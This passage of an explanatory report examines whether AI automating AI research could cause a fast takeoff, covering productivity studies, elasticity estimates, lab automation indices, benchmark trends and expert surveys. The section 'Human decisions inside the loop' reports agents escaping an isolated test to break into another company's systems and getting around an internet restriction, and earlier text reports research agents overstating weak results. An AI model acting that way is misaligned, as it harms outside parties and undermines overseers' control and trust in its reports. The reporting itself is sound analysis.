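| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

The gain from AI is smaller when the measure is closer to finished software. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, which makes the two poor substitutes. At that value, even unlimited AI-written code would bring only a limited gain in finished software.

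The researchers also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had generally risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. They could not tell whether the extra apps were worse or whether people needed more time to find them.

An AI laboratory would not have this last problem with its internal tools, because its own staff use them. The study also leaves out companies' private software, which includes most of the code that matters for training leading models. Each release may also contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases would miss. The GitHub figures are therefore a reason not to treat lines of code as progress, but they do not measure AI research.

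### Research tasks with and without a score

Anthropic tests every model it releases on the same AI research task, described in *When AI builds itself*. The model gets a program that trains a small AI and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

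These are Anthropic's own figures, and they measure how fast the finished program runs, not how fast research goes. If the original program was inefficient, some large gains may have been easy to find. AI companies have already spent years tuning the code that trains their main models, so the same AI would probably find much smaller gains there. But even a small gain there would be valuable because later experiments would need less computing time too.

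Anthropic also gave AI agents the open AI safety problem of how a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the strong model's best results. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

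In both tests, the AI could try something, look at the score and try again. Much research has no such score, because researchers have to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors could judge the results better than almost anyone.

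Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents proposed directions much like those the human researchers took. But they tested these ideas on small datasets that they put together by hand or generated, found little, and presented the weak negative results as discoveries. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never substantially changed course. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the work was not good enough, the agents mostly added caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

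Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample. The judges also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models.

A researcher could therefore hand the engineering to the tested models, but not the whole project. In the earlier example, this corresponds to making the coding ten times as fast while the other 50 days stay the same. The time saved depends on how long a person takes to choose the question, notice that an approach has failed and pick a better one.

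Anthropic has some evidence that its models are improving at such choices. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn during a session with Claude, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's choice with the researcher's. It preferred the choice of the best model of November 2025 51 percent of the time, and that of the best model of April 2026 64 percent of the time. These results do not show that the models have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

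### From more code to faster AI research

Kwa estimated how much faster research had become at Anthropic, which reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as before 2025. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not help with anything else. If *σ* is 1, each researcher then gets √8, or about 2.8, times as much done.

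The answer hardly changes for other plausible values of *σ*. For any *σ* from 0.5 to 2, researchers get between 2.75 and 2.91 times as much done. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people write eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees a lot of their time. If code is a good substitute, a smaller gain in coding speed is enough, because people choose to spend more time coding.

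Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because AI probably helps less with the most important code. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the estimate falls to about 2. The original figure of eight may also include code that people would never have bothered to write by hand. Anthropic itself says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

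The GitHub results give a reason to doubt the method. If those programmers also spent half their time coding, 17.3 times as many lines would imply that they got about four times as much done, but they published only 1.3 times as many releases. Either releases are a poor measure of what they got done, or much of the extra code was worth very little. If much of the extra code at Anthropic is also worth very little, Kwa's estimate is too high.

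More productive researchers don't speed up AI research by the same factor, because it also depends on compute. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

speed of research = (research labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

If researchers get 2.8 times as much done with the same compute, research goes only about 1.8 times as fast. They would have to get about 3.5 times as much done to double the speed of research. This may explain why Anthropic said AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress, even though its staff reported much larger gains in their own work.

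Under Greenblatt's formula, extra compute would also speed up research even if AI gave no further help. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which by itself would multiply the combined research input by about 1.6 each year. But the exponents are estimates, and the formula assumes *σ* is 1, so that enough research labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. If it can't, the formula is wrong for the very large increases in labour that matter most to takeoff.

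### Whether research labour can replace compute

If AI gave a laboratory a million extra researchers but no extra chips, those researchers might design experiments that need much less compute, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips to be free.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how AI companies responded to prices to see how well compute can substitute for researchers. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, that suggests the two are good substitutes. The data are 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each for one company in one year.

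Whitfill and Wu analysed these data in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured research compute as an amount of computation, *σ* was 2.58, which would make labour a very good substitute for compute. When they measured it by how many experiments it could run on models the size of the company's largest, *σ* was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

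The results differ because the largest models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest model needs a hundred times as much. Each calculation is then ten times cheaper, but a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. A company that now spends a larger share of its budget on compute is buying more of something that got cheaper, if the price is measured per calculation, or paying more for something it could not do without, if the price is measured per full-size experiment.

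Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu could not find out how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. That assumption weakens the second result most, because it makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company in every year. The data therefore can't show how companies traded researchers for experiments. The first result avoids this problem but ignores the growth of the models, which explained much of how companies spent their money in the second analysis.

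Whether *σ* is above or below 1 changes the threshold for explosive growth. When AI does all the research and compute stays fixed, Jones's equation gives singular growth if *λ* (how well researchers work in parallel) is larger than *β* (how quickly ideas get harder to find). That condition still applies if *σ* is above 1. If *σ* is below 1, *β* would have to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

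If *σ* is exactly 1, as in Greenblatt's formula, only part of *λ* counts. When labour was the only input, a *λ* of 0.8 and a *β* of 0.5 gave returns to research, *r*, of 1.3. Greenblatt's exponents reduce the effective *λ* to 0.8 × 0.55, or 0.44, which lowers *r* to 0.94. Growth is then slightly slower than exponential instead of singular.

A value below 1 would not necessarily make takeoff slow, however, since research could speed up a great deal before it ran into the limit. If labour and compute start out equally important, then with unlimited labour and fixed compute, total research effort could rise by at most:

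- 1.2 times if *σ* is 0.2
- 2 times if *σ* is 0.5
- 16 times if *σ* is 0.8

These limits are tighter than those for coding because people can use the time they save on coding for other work but can't turn it into chips. Whether compute would prevent a fast takeoff therefore depends on how far *σ* is below 1, and existing estimates are much too rough to show that. Newer work has not settled this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, accepts that compute for experiments could hold back AI progress but leaves this bottleneck out of its model.

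### Complexity and the time experiments take

AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to AI research without causing a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that friction will greatly weaken each round of improvement, so progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He also uses the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that further progress becomes harder as people understand more about intelligence.

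Lambert's main reason is that AI research involves much more than improving one score. An agent can run hundreds of small experiments to reduce a model's average error, but a leading model has to be good at many things, and a change that helps with one can harm another. When his team trained a model called Tülu 3, a small set of examples about following instructions also made it better at mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have made by steadily improving a score. The rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues support his view, since the agents did well at engineering but badly at deciding what to try.

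He also expects each extra agent to be less useful than the last. A researcher can keep three or four agents busy, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Copies of the same model also tend to produce the same ideas.

Large experiments add another delay, because companies never have enough compute and people argue over who gets it. Lambert doubts that a company would let AI systems spend billions of dollars of compute on their own. Interconnects had earlier suggested that a falling share of compute for research would be evidence against runaway progress, because if a little more research compute could produce it, companies would take compute away from paying customers.

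A reader who expects a rapid explosion replied in a comment on that earlier essay that these objections mostly apply to AI that assists people. The largest predicted speed-ups are for AI that is better than people at the whole job, including messy data work and choosing experiments. Such AI would not need a person to think of 400 tasks a day. The reader guessed that without AI's help, people would need three to ten years to get from AI that can do all the programming to AI that can do all the research.

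He also thought that a company would have good reason to give such AI plenty of compute. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability was already falling by a factor of 9 to 40 a year, and AI that made it fall much faster could save more compute than it used. Even if human researchers do not use extra compute well enough today, that is only weak evidence about how well AI researchers could use it.

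This is a fair reply to the objection about managing agents, but it is less convincing on judgement because it assumes that AI will learn the skill Lambert thinks it will lack. The comment suggests training AI to predict how experiments will turn out, or rewarding it for ideas that later improve a model. Both methods would score the AI's judgement, but mostly on small experiments, and skill at judging those might not carry over to large ones.

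People who expect a fast takeoff also think AI can reduce the need for large experiments, for example by learning more from small ones. If a run at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, researchers can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. Researchers already learn from small runs, though, and Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind does not change the conditions for an explosion. AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones. This is difficult. The safety method that worked in Anthropic's test, for example, did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

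AI could also choose better experiments. If one idea in ten works, a researcher whose picks work one time in five will make twice as many discoveries with the same compute. The most anyone could gain this way is tenfold, by never picking a bad idea. That would still be a very large gain, but in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents were weakest at choosing what to pursue.

More efficient training would also relieve the bottleneck on experiments by reducing the compute each one needs, but only if experiments can stay small while the best models improve. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better methods reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Researchers who can learn what they need from a model of that level can now run 700 experiments in the training time that one took in 2019. But if a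 company uses the better methods to train more capable models and still has to test ideas at full size, each test will take up as much of its compute as before.

### An estimate for AI progress as a whole

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also tries to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or compute. It measures AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In its model, the loop would keep accelerating only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared.

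Over ten points, gains of 9 percent per point make research about 2.4 times as productive, while gains of 15 percent make it about 4 times as productive. AI progress can still be very fast below the threshold as long as companies keep adding compute, but AI's own contribution would not be enough to keep progress accelerating.

This estimate bears more directly on takeoff than any of the trials, but it isn't an experiment and has no comparison group. It also depends on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which METR's first trial showed can be badly wrong. And an engineer who works faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. These are reasons to think 9 percent is too high. But the gain per point seems to have grown recently, so an average over the whole period may be too low for the newest models. The calculation does not rule out that AI will pass the threshold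 soon.

AI might also pass it only in a narrow sense. Models could become extremely good at making training more efficient, which would speed up that part of their own development, without becoming much better at other work. Progress would then accelerate on the measures that laboratories use for AI research, but people elsewhere would notice much less change.

Better estimates would need figures that only the companies have. The most useful would be how fast their training methods are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

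## Laboratory records, capability trends and expert surveys

In 2026, the leading AI companies began to publish some of the figures that outsiders had been asking for. The figures are self-reported, and most measure how much of the research work AI does rather than how much faster the work goes. Tests of finished models provide a partial check, because a strong feedback loop should eventually make the gains between successive models larger or bring them sooner.

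### How much of the research AI does

The simplest record is the share of a company's code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The paper also quotes a Google statement that AI now plays some part in almost all of Google's coding, technical design and search for research ideas.

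AI may write a large share of the code while speeding up the work only a little. If people write as much code as before and AI adds four times that amount, AI's share is 80 percent, even if little of the extra code was needed. Somebody also has to check the code, and human review has become the slow step at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

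In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index that covers more than code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution to use without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, a person gives a general instruction and supervises while AI completes most of the task.

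According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI worked at AL4 on 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It worked at AL3 or above on more than 90 percent of the research and at AL5 on none of it. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still gave 26 percent as the current figure on 17 October.

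Anthropic worked these figures out from internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink their slower forecasts if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Whether Anthropic has passed that mark depends on which level counts as automation, since it is far past it at AL3 but well short of it at AL4.

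As a rough calculation, suppose the 26 percent now takes people no time, another 64 percent takes half as long as before, and the last 10 percent takes as long as it did. Researchers then get about 2.4 times as much done. By Greenblatt's formula, which allows for the compute that research needs, research as a whole goes about 1.6 times as fast. If the middle 64 percent takes as long as before, research as a whole goes only about 1.2 times as fast. So the rise from 1 to 26 percent may have sped up research only modestly.

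OpenAI made a comparable claim on 6 September in *Research acceleration*. It said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so the system probably saves less time than the length of its tasks suggests.

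*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more participation by AI does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a system must help build a successor that either needs less work to make the next improvement of similar size or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. These gains must continue over successive systems to count as recursive self-improvement.

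Neither Anthropic's index nor OpenAI's claim measures this. Anthropic's repeated test, in which each new model tries to speed up the same small training program, comes closer. Later models achieve much larger gains, but the test doesn't show how much earlier models helped build later ones.

### The Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index should rise faster if AI's help is making new models better across the board. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

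Epoch AI found an earlier speedup in the index, with the best score growing about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. But AI still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code in January 2025, so AI's work on AI is unlikely to explain that speedup.

Ordinary growth in compute and ordinary research are enough to account for the present pace of AI progress, without a strengthening feedback loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that the compute used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these have the same effect as multiplying compute by 12 to 15 each year. By the paper's figures, each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, so the expected gain is 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the actual gain. The inputs are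 rough, and there is little data on training compute since 2024.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a document on a new model's abilities and risks, likewise found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat, which is hard to reconcile with AI rapidly taking over research.

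Dario Amodei took the opposite view that month in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He holds that AI's work on AI has already sped up progress. A month earlier, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) had reported that leading figures in AI thought that machines were beginning to accelerate their own development.

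Amodei's claim and his company's system card can both be true, since research that is 1.6 times as fast has sped up but not doubled its speed. Even that speedup might not appear in the index. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI could do more and more of the work while progress only continues at its old pace. Measuring AI's contribution would require knowing how fast the index would have risen without it.

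Better research also takes time to produce better models. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, and the research behind a model begins even earlier. A model released in September 2026 may therefore have benefited little from the automation that Anthropic measured in August. If the feedback loop strengthened over the summer, the effect would appear in the index only with later models.

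### Steeper measures

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much more abruptly. The test puts an AI into unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was 0.5 percent at launch in March 2026, 30 percent in July and 62.7 percent in early September. The Epoch index rose at its usual pace over the same months.

Someone who followed only ARC-AGI-3 might have concluded that takeoff had begun, even though the index showed nothing unusual. Scores on a single test can rise very quickly from near zero to near perfect. An index averages out such rises, just as a model's overall loss does.

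The September score also depended on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts, a gain of 37 points without further training. Changing this software, or scaffold, is one of the short loops Ord describes.

METR's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic reports that METR then found Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

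In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates by others put the recent doubling time at about four months. A strengthening loop would produce this kind of acceleration, but other causes could too. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so they can't reliably show whether the doubling time has kept falling.

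Such differences greatly affect forecasts. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Going from 16 hours to 512 hours, or roughly three months of full-time work, takes five doublings. If the horizon doubled every four months from March 2026, it would reach 512 hours in November 2027. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach that length in February 2029. AI would still fail at half the tasks of that length.

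Other tests have the same problem. Stanford University's institute for AI research finds that tests meant to stay hard for years become too easy within months (Stanford HAI, 2026). One of Anthropic's examples is a test in which AI has to reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code and data. AI succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and 15 months later the test was too easy to distinguish between the best models. The faster AI improves, the sooner researchers need new tests, so they could easily lack good measurements during a fast takeoff.

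Stanford HAI's figures also bear on whether one company could pull far ahead of the others, which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about in 2008. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 Elo points of one another in a ranking based on people's votes on their answers. A model with a 25-point lead wins only about 54 percent of comparisons. This fits Hanson's expectation that gains would spread among many firms. However, such votes are weak evidence about skill at AI research, and companies may have better unreleased models.

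### Whether the loop sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* draws on several of these records for its estimate that the loop does not yet sustain itself. Its threshold, a 15 percent rise in research productivity for each point on the Epoch index, comes from two estimates:

- The efficiency of training methods has roughly tripled each year, and so has the total effort spent on research, including compute for experiments. On this basis, 1 percent more effort eventually brings about 1 percent more efficiency.
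- Each 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

If a one-point rise in the index made research 15 percent more productive, efficiency would eventually rise by about 15 percent, which would add about one more point to the index. The paper estimates the actual effect at 9 percent, so each point leads to only about 0.6 of a further point. At that rate, the loop amplifies progress from other sources but cannot sustain itself.

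The conclusion is sensitive to the first estimate. The paper lists several figures for how fast training methods improve, and each implies a different threshold if the other numbers stay the same.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | What the estimate covers | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 13% |
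| 10 times | All stages of training | 7% |

The highest figure would put the threshold below 9 percent, and the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort may have grown faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is growing fivefold a year and efficiency only triples, each unit of effort produces less progress, and the threshold rises to about 23 percent.

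The 9 percent figure is no more certain, because the workers' reports it is based on vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 times. According to the paper, such figures are hard to interpret, but the upward trend is clear.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, describe the calculation as very loose and a first draft. They consider the most uncertain link to be the effect of more capable models on how fast methods improve. They list many reasons an acceleration might fizzle out but find none overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

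The loop could also pass the threshold only temporarily. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process a hundred times as efficient would cut the total compute needed by only about half. Progress would speed up and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other process too. The paper calls this a growth spurt. A few months of accelerating figures from a laboratory could be the start of an explosion or a growth spurt, and we might not be able to tell which from the figures alone.

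### Human decisions inside the loop

People at the laboratories still decide when the loop runs. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a security test in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It later put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

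In September, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

People made these decisions, which stopped work that AI could have continued. The decisions are evidence that takeoff speed will depend partly on what people permit, but not that people will always slow it much. A two-week pause lengthens a six-month round of improvement by about 8 percent. The same pause would double the length of a two-week round, and a company would give up much more progress by stopping. OpenAI also did not identify its own agents as the likely source of the attack until a week after it ended.

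People already supervise only a tiny part of what the agents do. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month, or nearly 400 a second. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system selected transcripts for later review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. Anthropic's staff can stop all of this work, but they do not set its pace step by step.

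If 30,000 agents were worth 30,000 good researchers, one would expect progress to have sped up dramatically, but the Epoch index shows no such change. Either most of the agents do routine work, or limited compute, human review and long training runs are holding them back, or the effect has yet to appear in released models.

### What experts expect of takeoff

Researchers who survey experts ask when AI will reach human level more often than they ask how fast it would improve from there. The 2023 AI Impacts survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, included a question about the speed of improvement. Respondents judged an argument describing a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Slightly more than half of those who answered gave the argument at least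 about an even chance of being broadly correct.

Experts were nearly evenly divided about an intelligence explosion, and most had no experience of AI doing research when they answered. The question was also about technology in general, so someone who expected AI software to improve explosively could still answer no because laboratories and factories are slow.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at leading AI companies. Company staff see results that outsiders do not, but they also have a stronger motive to believe that their work will transform the world. Because the sample is small, the interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

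The most prominent recent statement is the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They consider an intelligence explosion possible but uncertain, and think AI does not yet contribute enough to research to start one, though it is probably getting close.

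One argument starts with the size of the research workforce. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If AI matched the best of them at about today's running costs, one company's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. At the current pace of efficiency gains, that workforce would grow a hundredfold in months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

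Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on the returns to research, measured so that a value above 1 means acceleration. Eth and Davidson settled on a range of 0.5 to 2, and Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI. If returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues then consider what might get in the way.

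| Possible obstacle | Chan and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|
| Discoveries get harder to find | Probably would not prevent an explosion, though the data are limited |
| Compute for experiments | Mixed evidence; could prevent one if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs |
| Training data | Varies by field; AI can check its own attempts quickly in coding but not in biology |
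| Tasks that are hard to automate | Need not prevent one if automation is fast enough, but nobody knows which tasks will remain |
| Slow processes such as training runs | No direct evidence |

The paper adds more expert judgement than new evidence. Davidson and Eth are among its authors, and it takes its view of the threshold from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, so its agreement with those earlier studies does not independently confirm them. It also does not show what AI researchers in general believe, since people who doubted the argument are unlikely to have put their names to it. Still, senior people at competing companies and some of the industry's best-known critics agree on how uncertain the question is.

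Anthropic describes three possible futures, according to The Decoder. In the first, progress stalls, which Anthropic considers unlikely because it has seen no sign of flattening so far. In the second, where Anthropic places itself, people keep control of the direction of research, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The third is full recursive self-improvement. The absence of flattening is some evidence against an imminent stall, but a curve can look exponential until shortly before it levels off.

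Others think models are still far from being able to build improved successors. EconoTimes reports that the investor Ben Horowitz thinks four conditions for this have not yet been met.

Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2021, has become much more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He could still expect a gradual takeoff. The one he described always ended in very rapid progress, and people could lose control during a smooth acceleration if it came before they were ready.

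### Arrival dates

The best-known survey results concern arrival dates. Sarma and colleagues report that in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The 2023 median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Language models largely drafted the Sarma report, under human supervision.

Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, which could take decades however capable the machines are, so the 69 years between these dates are not a forecast of a slow takeoff. Different ways of asking about the same milestone can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

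The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that does better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

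These dates are much later than those many people at AI companies give, but we can't infer from them how fast AI would improve once it arrived. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 might think the last obstacles are very hard and that AI will improve explosively once researchers overcome them. The institute itself says recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress, which is a reason to expect earlier arrival but doesn't settle how long takeoff would last.
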